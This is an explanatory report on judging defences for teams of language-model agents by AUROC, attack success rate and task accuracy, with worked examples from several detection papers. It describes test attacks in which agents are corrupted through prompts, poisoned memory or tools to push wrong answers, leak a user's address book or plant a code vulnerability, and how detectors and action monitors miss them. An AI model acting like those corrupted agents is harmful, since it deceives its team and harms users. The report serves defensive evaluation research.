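# Judging Defences for Teams of AI Agents by AUROC, Attack Success Rate and Task Accuracy

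## Agent teams and the defences being judged

An agent team is a group of language-model agents that exchange messages to do one task. Research papers usually call it a multi-agent system. An agent here is a large language model with some software around it. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent by four parts: the model, a role, a memory that holds earlier exchanges and outside knowledge, and tools such as a web search engine. According to *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of such systems, a team needs at least two participants whose outputs can affect one another. The participants may all run on the same model.

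Mutual influence also makes a team vulnerable, because an attacker who corrupts one agent can reach the others through its messages. Many defences therefore try to find the corrupted agent and cut it off. Wang and colleagues started this line of work in February 2025 with G-Safeguard. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed in August, and *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced XG-Guard in December.

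Researchers judge these defences by three numbers. AUROC measures how well the detector ranks malicious agents above benign ones. Attack success rate (ASR) measures how much harm remains after the defence acts. Task accuracy measures how much of the team's work is still correct.

### Eight agents and one question

Suppose eight agents receive a multiple-choice question whose right answer is B. Three of them are malicious and argue for D. Each agent writes a first answer with its reasoning. In each of the next three rounds, every agent reads its neighbours' messages and answers again. After the third round, the team takes a majority vote.

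At the start, the vote would go five to three for B. If one benign agent changes its answer to D, the vote ties at four to four. If two do, the team answers D, although the attacker directly compromised only three of its eight members.

The topology, or the pattern of who sends messages to whom, determines each agent's neighbours. The tests use four topologies: a chain, where agents pass messages along a line; a star, where one central agent connects to all the others; a tree, where the links branch; and a random graph, where links are placed by chance. Topology can change how far a false claim spreads. Wang and colleagues corrupted some agents' prompts and gave the teams multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge from CommonsenseQA. With DeepSeek-V3 agents and no defence, the share of agents that behaved wrongly rose over three rounds from 24% to 55% in a chain, and from 25% to 74%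 in a star. With GPT-4o agents, it rose by about 12 percentage points in both, so the spread depends on the model as well as the topology.

Papers differ in what they mean by a "round". In Wang and colleagues' formal description, an agent waits until all the agents it listens to have finished, then reads what they wrote in the same round. In *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), agents read their neighbours' messages from the previous round. In a chain of eight agents with a malicious one at the head, a false claim could reach the last agent within one round under the same-round rule, but it moves only one link per round under the previous-round rule. "After three rounds" can therefore mean rather different amounts of exposure.

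*When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the round-based design with asynchronous teams, in which each agent keeps a queue of tasks and runs whenever the work it depends on is ready. One agent may run five times while another sits idle. Graph-based detectors tested in both settings had an F1 (a score that penalises both missed attackers and false alarms) of 0.72 with rounds and 0.38 without. Xu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which is a reason for some caution about the size of the gap. Still, a harm figure taken "after round three" has no direct equivalent in a team without shared rounds.

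### How the tests corrupt an agent

The experimenters play the attacker and can attack an agent in three ways. They can alter its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before any question, so that the agent argues for wrong answers. They can insert false records of earlier conversations or false reference material into its memory. Or they can make it use its tools to harm the user, for example by stealing private data.

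For prompt attacks, the three papers use CommonsenseQA, MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics). For tool attacks, they use InjecAgent, a set of scenarios in which an agent meets harmful instructions while using tools. Memory attacks follow a set-up called PoisonRAG, and the BlindGuard and XG-Guard papers add a memory version of CommonsenseQA.

A detector that reads only messages has to catch all of these corruptions, even though they can look different from outside. An agent with a poisoned memory may have ordinary instructions and reason sensibly from false records, while an agent in a tool attack may start looking for someone's personal details in the middle of an unrelated task.

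### The detect-and-isolate pipeline

G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and XG-Guard use nearly the same pipeline and differ mainly in the detector. AUROC, attack success rate and task accuracy are each measured at a different point in that pipeline.

1. The defence turns messages into vectors. A sentence encoder, which is a small pretrained language model, maps each agent's answer to a list of a few hundred numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. G-Safeguard also encodes the messages that travel along each link.

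2. A graph model gives every agent an anomaly score. It treats agents as points and message links as lines between them, and it combines an agent's own vector with those of the agents around it. The same answer can thus look normal in one discussion and odd in another. Evaluators compute AUROC here, from the scores and the true identities of the malicious agents. Nobody has removed anything yet.

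3. A rule picks the agents to act on. The rule may be a threshold, which selects every agent whose score exceeds a set value, or a removal budget, which selects a fixed number of top scorers whatever their scores.

4. The defence cuts the selected agents' links. G-Safeguard removes only outgoing links, so a flagged agent can still listen. Pan and colleagues remove links in both directions. Miao and colleagues also describe a two-way cut, though the formula they print drops only the links on which a flagged agent sends.

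5. The other agents carry on with the messages that still reach them. Evaluators read the attack success rate here, after the intervention has had time to work; ASR@3 is the value after three rounds.

6. The team gives its answer, by majority vote, through an agent that writes a summary, or by taking the last agent's output. Task accuracy comes from this final answer.

Miao and colleagues corrupt exactly three agents in every test scenario and set the budget in step 3 so that the defence removes exactly three. Pan and colleagues also set the budget to three. When the budget equals the number of corrupted agents, every false alarm is also a miss, because removing a benign agent leaves a malicious one in the team. Miao and colleagues justify the budget by saying that some detectors give nearly every agent a high score, so a simple threshold would silence the whole team. That is a fair reason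 for an experiment, but the operator of a real team wouldn't know how many agents an attacker had corrupted, and Miao and colleagues call their threshold variant the more realistic setting.

The direction of the cut matters most when the detector is wrong. If G-Safeguard flags a benign agent by mistake, that agent can no longer send messages to the others, but it still receives theirs and can still correct its own answer. A two-way cut would also block incoming messages, leaving the agent to work alone.

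Agents may still vote after their links are cut. BlindGuard's published algorithm forms the final answer from all the agents' responses, which would include those of isolated agents. In the eight-agent example, if the defence isolates exactly the three attackers and the five benign agents keep to B, the vote is five to three. Luo and colleagues use a different kind of defence that removes flagged agents from the vote, which would make it five to nothing.

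Cutting off an attacker also does not undo the harm it has already done. Wang and colleagues concede that some other agents have already gone wrong by the time G-Safeguard identifies an attacker. Yang and colleagues make the general point that "containment is not recovery", because a false claim that an agent has copied into its memory stays there after the source stops sending messages.

### Three detectors

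G-Safeguard learns from labelled attackers. Wang and colleagues generated conversations in teams with different densities of links, made some agents attackers, and trained a graph neural network to tell attacked agents from the rest. The network updates each agent's vector several times using information from the agents that send it messages, then outputs the probability that the agent is under attack. It doesn't need a fixed team size. In one experiment, they trained it on teams of eight and applied it, without retraining, to teams of 20 to 80.

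The labels are hard to obtain because somebody has to know in advance what an attack looks like and mark the agents that carry it out. A detector trained on one kind of attack may also miss another. BlindGuard avoids the need for labels by training only on conversations without attacks. It creates artificial abnormal examples by taking the vectors of a few normal agents and shifting each in a random direction, by a distance proportional to the vector's length. Each agent's representation combines its own vector, those of its neighbours and the average over the whole team. Training pulls the representations of normal agents together and pushes the distorted ones away.

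When BlindGuard runs, the score of agent $i$ in a team of $N$ is its average similarity to the team with the sign reversed:

$$s_i = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)$$

Here $z_i$ is the agent's representation and $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. So BlindGuard rates an agent as suspicious when it is unlike its team.

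In an idealised case, the five agents that argue for B have similarity 1 to one another and 0 to the three malicious agents that argue for D, which also have similarity 1 to one another. The sum includes the agent itself, so each B agent scores −5/8 and each D agent −3/8, and the malicious agents correctly get the higher scores. If two benign agents switch to D before the detector runs, five agents argue for D and three for B. The scores then swap, and the three highest belong to the benign agents that still have the right answer. Real vectors never separate this neatly, but the example shows why acting early matters. Miao and colleagues run BlindGuard right after the first answers, before the next exchange of messages. In their measurements, three rounds took 0.56 minutes with it and 0.53 without, so it adds little time.

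XG-Guard also trains only on normal conversations and assumes that most agents are benign. Pan and colleagues argue that an attack may be confined to a few words of an otherwise ordinary answer, and that a single vector for the whole answer can obscure them. Their detector therefore encodes each answer twice, once as a whole and once token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). At each level, it averages the encodings across all agents to represent the theme of the discussion, and scores each agent by its distance from that theme.

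Combining the two scores takes some care. A few odd words can drag the word-level theme towards the attack, after which the benign agents look like the outliers. Pan and colleagues put both scores on a common scale and weight the word-level one by its covariance with the sentence-level one:

$$s = s_{\text{sentence}} + \mathrm{Cov}(s_{\text{sentence}}, s_{\text{word}}) \cdot s_{\text{word}}$$

When the two levels tend to rank agents the same way, their covariance is positive and the word-level score reinforces the sentence-level score. The formula reverses the word-level score if the rankings tend to be opposite, because the covariance is then negative. The method therefore relies on the sentence-level scores being roughly right. The word-level scores also show an operator which words made an agent look suspicious, though they sometimes highlight punctuation marks. Pan, Liu and colleagues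 (2026) published the paper under the same title in July 2026 at ACL, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

### Other ways to intervene

Xu and colleagues object to isolation because a complex task may fail when the defence removes an agent that the task depends on. Several newer systems leave the agent in place.

One alternative is to correct messages. Luo and colleagues have a language model check each answer sentence by sentence and attach corrections to false claims, so the sound parts of the message still reach the other agents. Xu and colleagues correct the agent instead by shifting its activations, the numbers inside the model as it writes, towards the pattern of normal reasoning. Yang and colleagues report that *SAIGuard* (2026) predicts how each message would change the team's state and intercepts harmful ones before they are delivered.

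Other defences block single actions, such as one call to a privileged tool, and let the agent continue with everything else. Others filter tool output to keep harmful text from a web page or a database out of an agent's context.

The three measures don't suit all of these defences equally well. A defence that blocks single actions may never rank agents, and AUROC can't be computed without agent scores. Attack success rate and task accuracy still apply, since the attack either works or fails and the team still has a task to complete.

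Detect-and-isolate defences can be judged by AUROC, attack success rate and task accuracy, but a good result on one measure may not mean a good result on the others. A better detector should cut off more attackers, which should reduce harm and help the team get more answers right. However, the remaining harm also depends on the rule that picks which agents to isolate, when they are cut off, and how readily benign agents believe what they have already read. The final answer then depends on a vote, which can absorb a few wrong agents but can also suffer when the defence silences good ones. In Pan and colleagues' own results, XG-Guard ranks agents better than BlindGuard in all 24 combinations of topology and attack, yet it leaves a higher attack success rate in two of them.

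## How AUROC scores a detector

A detector gives every agent an anomaly score, and the defence flags agents that score above a threshold for isolation. An evaluator who knows which agents are malicious can then calculate two rates. The true positive rate is the share of malicious agents that the defence flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign agents that it flags. A lower threshold catches more malicious agents but also tends to flag more benign ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises this trade-off over every possible threshold.

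### Sweeping the threshold

In a team of three malicious agents (M) and five benign ones (B), detector 1 might rank the agents, from most to least suspicious, as M M B B B B M B. With the threshold above every score, the defence flags no agents, so the true and false positive rates are both zero. Lowering the threshold past the top two agents raises the true positive rate to 2/3. The next four agents are benign, and each adds 1/5 to the false positive rate, which reaches 0.8 before the defence catches the third attacker. The last agent brings the false positive rate to 1.

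The ROC curve plots these points, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical. Each malicious agent moves the curve up by a third, and each benign agent moves it right by a fifth. The area under the curve is made up of four strips 0.2 wide and 2/3 high and one strip 0.2 wide and 1 high, which add up to 0.73.

Counting pairs gives the same number. Three attackers and five benign agents make 15 pairs of one attacker and one benign agent. The top two attackers outrank all five benign agents and the third outranks one, so detector 1 ranks 11 of the 15 pairs correctly, or 0.73. The two methods agree because each step to the right on the curve represents one benign agent, and the curve's height at that step is the share of attackers ranked above that agent.

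Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists, and theirs is still a standard statistical account. In this report's terms, with $n_M$ malicious and $n_B$ benign agents, their formula is

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_M n_B}\sum_{i \in M}\sum_{j \in B} S(s_i, s_j)$$

where $S$ is 1 if the malicious agent has the higher score, 1/2 if the scores tie and 0 otherwise. In their worked example, a reader rated 109 brain scans on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. The 51 abnormal and 58 normal scans make 2,958 pairs. The reader ranked 2,487 of them correctly and gave equal ratings in 310, so the area is (2,487 + 155)/2,958, or 0.893.

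A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. Many papers report AUROC as a percentage. A value well below 50% means the detector tends to rank benign agents as more suspicious than malicious ones. Xu and colleagues measured 18.43% for TAM, a general method for finding odd points in a graph, on CommonsenseQA teams without shared rounds. Reversing the sign of TAM's scores would have given an AUROC of about 82%.

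### Why a threshold-free number is useful

Detectors score on different scales. G-Safeguard outputs probabilities and BlindGuard outputs negative average similarities, so a threshold of 0.5 would not mean the same thing for both. AUROC avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. It also requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed, a property that Hanley and McNeil considered especially important.

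Comparing defences at whatever thresholds they come with can be quite misleading. Song, Du and colleagues (2026), in *GRAD*, tested defences for single agents on Decomp, a set of attacks that split a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps. Their adaptation of a defence called AgentArmor caught 98.9% of attacks, the second-highest share of the seven defences in that comparison. But it also flagged 91.4% of benign cases. If a yes-or-no detector has only one operating point, the area under the straight lines through that point is

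$$\frac{\text{TPR} + 1 - \text{FPR}}{2}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. AgentArmor's area is therefore 0.54, which is barely better than chance.

The Sequential Monitor defence caught every attack and flagged 36.2% of benign cases, while the GRAD detector caught 95.4% of attacks and flagged 13.8% of benign cases. Neither is better on both rates, so the choice depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. A researcher who doesn't know that has good reason to compare whole ROC curves. If one detector's curve is never below the other's, that detector catches at least as large a share of attacks at every false positive rate, and its AUROC can't be lower.

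### Two detectors with the same AUROC

When two ROC curves cross, comparing only the areas under them can miss an important difference between the detectors. Suppose detector 2 ranks the same eight agents as M B B M M B B B. Its top attacker outranks five benign agents, and the other two outrank three each. Detector 2 therefore has 5 + 3 + 3 = 11 correct pairs and also scores 11/15, or 0.73.

If each detector removes three agents, detector 1 catches two attackers and detector 2 catches one. If each removes five, detector 1 still catches two, because the two extra agents it removes are benign, while detector 2 catches all three. An operator who can lose at most three agents should choose detector 1, and one who can lose five should choose detector 2, but AUROC doesn't help either operator make that choice.

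### What the number leaves out

AUROC doesn't show where to set the threshold, and the chosen threshold can still be poor when a detector ranks cases well. On MRT, a test of risky tool use, Song and colleagues measured an AUROC of 86.60% for GRAD. At thresholds chosen on separate development data, GRAD caught 83.3% of attacks but flagged 58.0% of benign cases. An earlier version of the detector flagged 86 of 150 benign cases (57%) in the MRT test data, although its thresholds had been chosen to keep the false positive rate within 10% on the development data. Song and colleagues note that each threshold was based on only a few dozen examples and transferred poorly.

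Small changes in the threshold can matter too. Xu and colleagues propose AcMAS, a detector that reads a model's activations instead of its messages. They found that it worked best with a threshold of 0.12. At 0.08 it flagged 12% of benign agents, and at 0.16 it missed 15% of malicious ones. For a fixed set of scores, the AUROC is the same at all three thresholds.

AUROC also does not measure calibration, which is whether a score can be read as a probability. Squaring a set of probabilities turns 0.9 into 0.81 but leaves their order, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. An operator who wants to isolate any agent that is more likely than not to be malicious needs calibrated scores, and AUROC provides no evidence that the scores are calibrated.

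AUROC is undefined for a run with no attacker, because there are no malicious-benign pairs and the formula divides by zero. The false positive rate is still defined, and it is the natural measure for such runs. In Xu and colleagues' tests, G-Safeguard flagged 20% of benign agents on average in CommonsenseQA teams. If that rate held with no attacker present, a team of eight would have 1.6 agents flagged per check on average. The rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across runs, so the false alarms probably cluster, with some teams losing most of their members and others losing none.

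### Averaging within teams or pooling across them

A test usually covers many teams. Evaluators can compute AUROC within each team and average the results, or they can pool all the agents' scores and compute it once. The two methods can give very different values.

Suppose team X discusses an open-ended topic on which honest answers vary, and its scores run high. Its malicious agents score 0.7 to 0.9 and its benign agents 0.5 to 0.6. Team Y's malicious agents score 0.3 to 0.4 and its benign agents 0.1 to 0.2. Each team has three malicious and five benign agents. Within each team, every malicious agent scores above every benign one, so the average of the two teams' AUROCs is 1. Pooling the teams gives six malicious and ten benign agents, or 60 malicious-benign pairs. In 15 of those pairs, a malicious agent from Y scores below a benign agent from X, so the pooled AUROC is 45/60, or 0.75.

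*Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) describes the same effect in general terms: inconsistent rankings between groups can lower the overall figure even when each group's own ranking is good. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a work on medical prediction, gives the exact relation for two groups. Applied to any number of teams, it becomes

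$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_{g}\sum_{h} p_M(g)\, p_B(h)\, A_{gh}$$

Here $p_M(g)$ is the share of all malicious agents that belong to team $g$, $p_B(h)$ is the share of all benign agents that belong to team $h$, and $A_{gh}$ is the probability that a malicious agent from $g$ outscores a benign agent from $h$. For teams X and Y, all the shares are one half, which gives (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75.

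Pooling matters if the same threshold applies to every team. A threshold of 0.45 would flag all eight agents in X and none in Y. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) illustrates this with risk scores for defendants awaiting trial, where the share of people scoring above a single cutoff differs between demographic groups.

The pooled AUROC can also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose a detector can tell that a team of eight is under attack, but not which three members are the attackers. It scores everyone in that team above everyone in a clean team of eight, and ranks the attacked team's members at random. Its expected AUROC within the attacked team is 0.5. When the teams are pooled, the three attackers also outrank all eight clean-team agents, so the expected figure rises to 31.5 out of 39 pairs, or 0.81. That increase would not help a defence choose which agents to isolate.

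The right calculation depends on how the defence uses the scores. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) recommends averaging when rankings are used only within each task, and pooling when a common score ranks examples across tasks. By that rule, the average suits a defence with a fixed removal budget per team, and the pooled figure suits one that uses a shared threshold.

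Averaging also drops any group that lacks one of the two labels. *When Does Exercise-Specific Joint Selection Help?* (2026), a study of detectors for incorrectly performed physical exercises, could compute AUROC for only 51 of its 60 combinations of person and exercise. In an agent test, the clean runs would be left out in the same way, and a reader couldn't tell from the average how many there were.

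### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of flagged agents that are malicious. Recall is another name for the true positive rate. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either is low. All three describe one particular decision, so they separate the two detectors that AUROC could not.

| Measure | Detector 1, budget 3 | Detector 2, budget 3 | Detector 1, budget 5 | Detector 2, budget 5 |
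|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Recall | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The average of many F1 scores generally differs from the F1 calculated from average precision and recall. For G-Safeguard on CommonsenseQA, Xu and colleagues report a mean precision of 0.72 and a mean recall of 0.82, which would combine to an F1 of 0.77. They report a mean F1 of 0.74, but averaging can produce this difference, so it need not be a mistake. In an example in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), two batches of 10 and 90 cases have an average F1 of 73.3%, while pooling the cases before calculating F1 gives 79.6%.

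The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. Researchers usually estimate the area under it by average precision, the mean of the precision values at each attacker's position in the ranking. Detector 1 ranks the attackers 1st, 2nd and 7th, so its average precision is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/7)/3, or 0.81. Detector 2 gets (1/1 + 2/4 + 3/5)/3, or 0.70. *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) shows that average precision puts more emphasis than AUROC on true positives near the top of the list. That suits a defence that can remove only a few agents, but the operator with a budget of five would still do better with detector 2.

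Average precision also depends on how common attackers are. Replacing each benign agent in the example with ten and keeping the order otherwise unchanged would leave both AUROCs at 0.73, but would lower average precision to 0.69 for detector 1 and 0.41 for detector 2.

### When attackers are rare

The tests described so far use a lot of attackers, often three agents in eight. A real deployment might have one in a thousand, or none for months. If $\pi$ is the share of agents that are malicious, then

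$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

The table applies this formula to two sets of rates that Xu and colleagues measured on CommonsenseQA. G-Safeguard had an AUROC of 94.32%, a recall of 0.82 and a false positive rate of 0.20. AcMAS had an AUROC of 99.41%, a recall of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.04.

| Share of agents that are malicious | Precision at G-Safeguard's rates | Precision at AcMAS's rates |
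|---|---|---|
| 3 in 8 | 71% | 93% |
| 1 in 10 | 31% | 73% |
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 19% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 2% |

When attackers are rare, most of the agents a detector flags can be benign. If 10 of 1,000 agents are malicious, a detector with G-Safeguard's true and false positive rates catches about 8 of them. It also flags 198 of the 990 benign agents, so about 24 in every 25 flagged agents are benign. Even with AcMAS, which has a nearly perfect AUROC, about four in five flagged agents would be benign.

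These calculations assume that the two rates stay the same as attackers become rarer, which may not be true. BlindGuard compares each agent with its whole team, so the number of attackers affects the scores. In the idealised eight-agent example, three attackers scored −3/8 against −5/8 for benign agents. A lone attacker would score −1/8 against −7/8, a much wider gap. Rare attackers could therefore be easier to pick out in the teams that have them. But this would not reduce false alarms in teams without an attacker, which are nearly all teams when attacks are rare.

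### Agents, messages or whole runs

An AUROC or a precision figure also depends on what the evaluator counts as one case. G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and XG-Guard score agents, while the evaluation in *SAIGuard* counts messages. On the PoisonRAG memory attack, *SAIGuard* reports a precision of 98.36%, a recall of 99.01% and an F1 of 98.68% for identifying hazardous messages. SAIGuard sets its threshold from clean runs, at the median error plus three times a robust measure of spread, so these figures describe its performance at one threshold. They can't be compared directly with an AUROC for agents, because the unit and the kind of measure both differ.

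Scoring a detector by message instead of by agent can change the result even when the detector's decisions are the same. In a star of eight agents, the central agent sends seven messages per round and each outer agent sends one. Suppose the central agent and two outer agents are malicious, and the detector flags every message from the centre but misses the other two attackers. It has caught seven of nine malicious messages, a recall of 78%, but only one of three malicious agents, a recall of 33%. Scoring by message gives more weight to agents that send more messages. That may be reasonable if the aim is to limit exposure to false claims, but it would overstate how well the defence finds attackers.

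The GRAD detector scores a larger unit, the whole record of a single agent's operations. Its AUROC of 97.19% on Decomp measures how well it ranks attacked records above benign ones. One score for a whole team's run could justify stopping the run, but it would not identify which agent to isolate. Calculating AUROC for such a score would also require clean runs as the benign half of each pair.

A detector's false positive rate depends on whether it is counted per agent or per run. Suppose an operator stops a run whenever the detector flags any of the run's eight agents, and false positives are independent across agents. A false positive rate of 4% per agent then stops 28% of clean runs, and a rate of 20% stops 83%.

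## What attack success rate counts

Attack success rate (ASR) measures the harm that remains after a defence has acted on a detector's ranking. It is always the number of cases in which the attack succeeded divided by the total number of cases, but papers differ in what they count as a case and as a success. A case can be one agent, one task or one whole run, and the choice can make the same defence look excellent or useless.

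### Three definitions

Pan and colleagues count agents. Their ASR is the proportion of agents that show "malicious or incorrect behavior". For $T$ tasks, with a set $E$ of agents that the evaluator counts in each task, the agent-level rate after round $r$ is

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{agent}}@r = \frac{1}{T\,|E|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i \in E} \mathbb{1}[\text{agent } i \text{ behaves wrongly on task } t \text{ after round } r]$$

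where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Miao and colleagues also report ASR@3, and their figures fit the same definition.

An evaluator can instead ignore the individual agents and look only at what the team tells its user. If $a_t$ is the answer that the attacker wants on task $t$ and $\hat{y}_t$ is the team's final answer, the answer-level rate is

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{answer}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_t = a_t]$$

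Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, count whole runs. ORBIT is a framework for testing attacks and defences on teams of agents that browse the web, write code or operate a desktop computer. After each run, a language model acting as judge gives every agent $i$ a compromise score $C_i$. The score is 0 if the agent refused to take part in the attack, 0.5 if it planned steps that would advance the attack but did not carry them out, and 1 if it executed harmful actions. The attack succeeds in a run if any agent scores 1, so the run-level rate over $T$ runs is

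$$\text{ASR}_{\text{run}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big[\max_i C_{i,t} = 1\big]$$

Hagag and colleagues also average the compromise scores of the $n$ agents in a run to get the run's propagation depth, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i C_i$, which measures how widely the attack spread.

### One run under all three

Suppose the eight agents from the earlier example can also send email. Three are malicious. They argue for the wrong answer, D, and try to get the user's address book sent to an outsider. By the end of the run, one malicious agent has sent the address book, and the other two have drafted the email but not sent it. All five benign agents refuse to help. Four of them give the right answer, B. The fifth answers C because it misread the question, not because of the attack. The vote is four for B, three for D and one for C, so the team answers B.

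| What the evaluator counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Benign agents with a wrong answer | 1 of 5, or 20% |
| All agents with a wrong answer | 4 of 8, or 50% |
| Benign agents that answer D | 0 of 5, or 0% |
| Runs in which the team answers D | 0 of 1, or 0% |
| Runs in which some agent sends the address book | 1 of 1, or 100% |
| Propagation depth | (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/8, or 25% |

If a hundred runs all went this way, an evaluator could correctly report an attack success rate of 0%, 20% or 100%. The answer-level rate is 0% because the user got the right answer, and the run-level rate is 100% because the user lost the address book. Each describes part of what happened. The agent-level rate of 20% is odd because it comes entirely from an honest mistake.

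The run-level rate also tends to rise with team size. If each agent independently has a 5% chance of carrying out the harmful act, at least one does so in 34% of runs with eight agents and in 64% of runs with 20. The agent-level rate is 5% in both. However, the agent-level rate can fall even when the attack succeeds on more agents. Miao and colleagues tested larger teams with the PoisonRAG memory attack and no defence. After three rounds, the ASR was 29.51% in teams of 20 and 20.92% in teams of 50, or five or six agents in the smaller team and about ten in the larger one.

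The definition can also favour defences that check actions over defences that isolate agents. An isolated agent can still send the email unless it also loses its tools. A defence that isolates all three attackers before they send any messages could therefore protect every benign agent and still leave the run-level rate at 100%. A monitor that checks each action before it happens can stop the email. In one of ORBIT's tests, several agents fix separate bugs in the same software project while one compromised agent tries to slip in a vulnerability. Hagag and colleagues found that the attack succeeded in 72% of runs without a defence and in 12% with such a monitor. That drop can't be compared with a drop in BlindGuard's ASR@3, which counts something different.

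### Which agents stay in the denominator

Miao and colleagues do not state which agents they count, but they probably leave out the three attackers. Their CommonsenseQA attack success rates for the main comparison are all multiples of 1/300. The accuracies they report for the same questions without an attack are multiples of 1/60, which suggests 60 questions. Sixty questions and five uncorrupted agents make 300 answers. With all eight agents there would be 480, and a rate such as 42.33% would not correspond to a whole number of answers.

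Counting only the benign agents seems the better choice, because an attacker that argues for the wrong answer is always counted as wrong, whatever the defence does. Including three such attackers in a team of eight turns a benign-agent rate $r$ into $(5r + 3)/8$. In chains under the prompt attack, Miao and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 42.33% with no defence and 19.33% with G-Safeguard. If they had counted the attackers too, the rates would have been 64% and 50%. The defence's benefit would have shrunk from 23 percentage points to about 14, even though every agent behaved the same.

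Isolating agents can also distort the rate. Suppose a defence isolates two of the malicious agents in the example and, by mistake, the benign agent that answered C. If the evaluator counts only benign agents that are still connected, the rate falls from 20% to 0%, and the false alarm improves the defence's score. A defence that isolated the whole team would leave no cases to count. It is safer to fix the set $E$ before the defence acts and keep every benign agent in it.

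Failed runs can change the denominator too. When Miao and colleagues replaced BlindGuard's removal budget with a threshold, two of the eight resulting rates were 22.41% and 29.31%. Neither is a multiple of 1/300, but both are multiples of 1/290, as if two of the 60 questions had dropped out. The effect is small here, but it could be larger in a test where an attack often makes agents crash or give unreadable answers, since the attack may have done the most damage in those runs.

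### Which round the evaluator reads

An attack that spreads through messages takes time, so its success rate depends on the round in which it is measured. The table gives Miao and colleagues' results for the memory attack on CommonsenseQA in random topologies, as percentages of agents.

| Model behind the agents | Defence | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 23.0 | 38.7 | 48.0 |
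| Qwen3-8B | BlindGuard | 15.0 | 22.3 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | G-Safeguard | 8.7 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 12.0 | 21.3 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | BlindGuard | 4.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | G-Safeguard | 3.7 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the attack success rate without a defence more than doubles between round 1 and round 3. BlindGuard's advantage over no defence grows from 8 percentage points to 21, mostly because the undefended rate is higher by then. The relative reduction grows much less, from 35% to 44%. Reporting only round 1 would make the defence look weak, and reporting only the point difference at round 3 would make it look as if it had become far more effective over time.

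The prompt attack was stronger. With the same topology and model, the attack success rate without a defence rose from 40.7% to 75.3%, and with BlindGuard it rose from 29.0% to 46.0%. With G-Safeguard it rose only from 18.7% to 21.0%.

The agents' model affects ASR as much as the round does. Miao and colleagues report that BlindGuard's AUROC is similar with both models, but its ASR@3 is 27.0% with Qwen3-8B and 8.7% with the other model. They attribute this to Qwen3-8B being the weaker model, which complies more readily with adversarial prompts and strays from the question more often. The gap therefore comes mainly from the agents being protected, and comparing ASRs across papers that use different models would confuse differences between the models with differences between the defences.

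Even the ranking of two defences can change between rounds. In tree topologies under the memory attack, with GPT-4o-mini, BlindGuard had the lower rate after round 1 (5.0% against G-Safeguard's 6.7%), but G-Safeguard had the lower rate after round 3 (6.7% against 7.7%). These gaps are five and three answers out of 300, so neither is good evidence that one defence is better.

ASR@3 also measures agents only after round 3, which suits wrong answers better than harmful acts. An agent can correct a wrong answer from round 2 before the final vote, but it cannot undo a leak of private data. In star topologies under the tool attack, the undefended rate fell from 48.2% after round 2 to 43.6% after round 3. If the evaluators counted the same agents both times, at least 48.2% of them had behaved wrongly at some point, so the round 3 figure understates the total. ORBIT's run-level rate avoids this problem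 because it counts a run as a success for the attacker if a harmful act occurs at any time.

### What counts as success

A targeted attack succeeds only if it produces the result the attacker chose, while an untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong result. In the eight-agent run, the benign agent that answered C counts as an untargeted success but not a targeted one.

Counting only answers that match the attacker's target excludes most, but not all, honest mistakes. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so if 20% of agents made honest mistakes spread evenly over the four wrong ones, 5% of agents would pick the attacker's answer by chance. The true figure could be higher, since an attacker has good reason to choose the most tempting wrong option. In a mathematics test such as GSM8K, an honest error would rarely match the attacker's number.

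However, targeted counting can miss real damage. If the malicious agents argue for D so confusingly that two benign agents abandon B for C, the attack has harmed the team without producing the answer the attacker wanted. If the attacker only wants the team to fail, the untargeted version of the answer-level rate is the right one. It is the share of tasks that the team gets wrong, or one minus its accuracy under attack.

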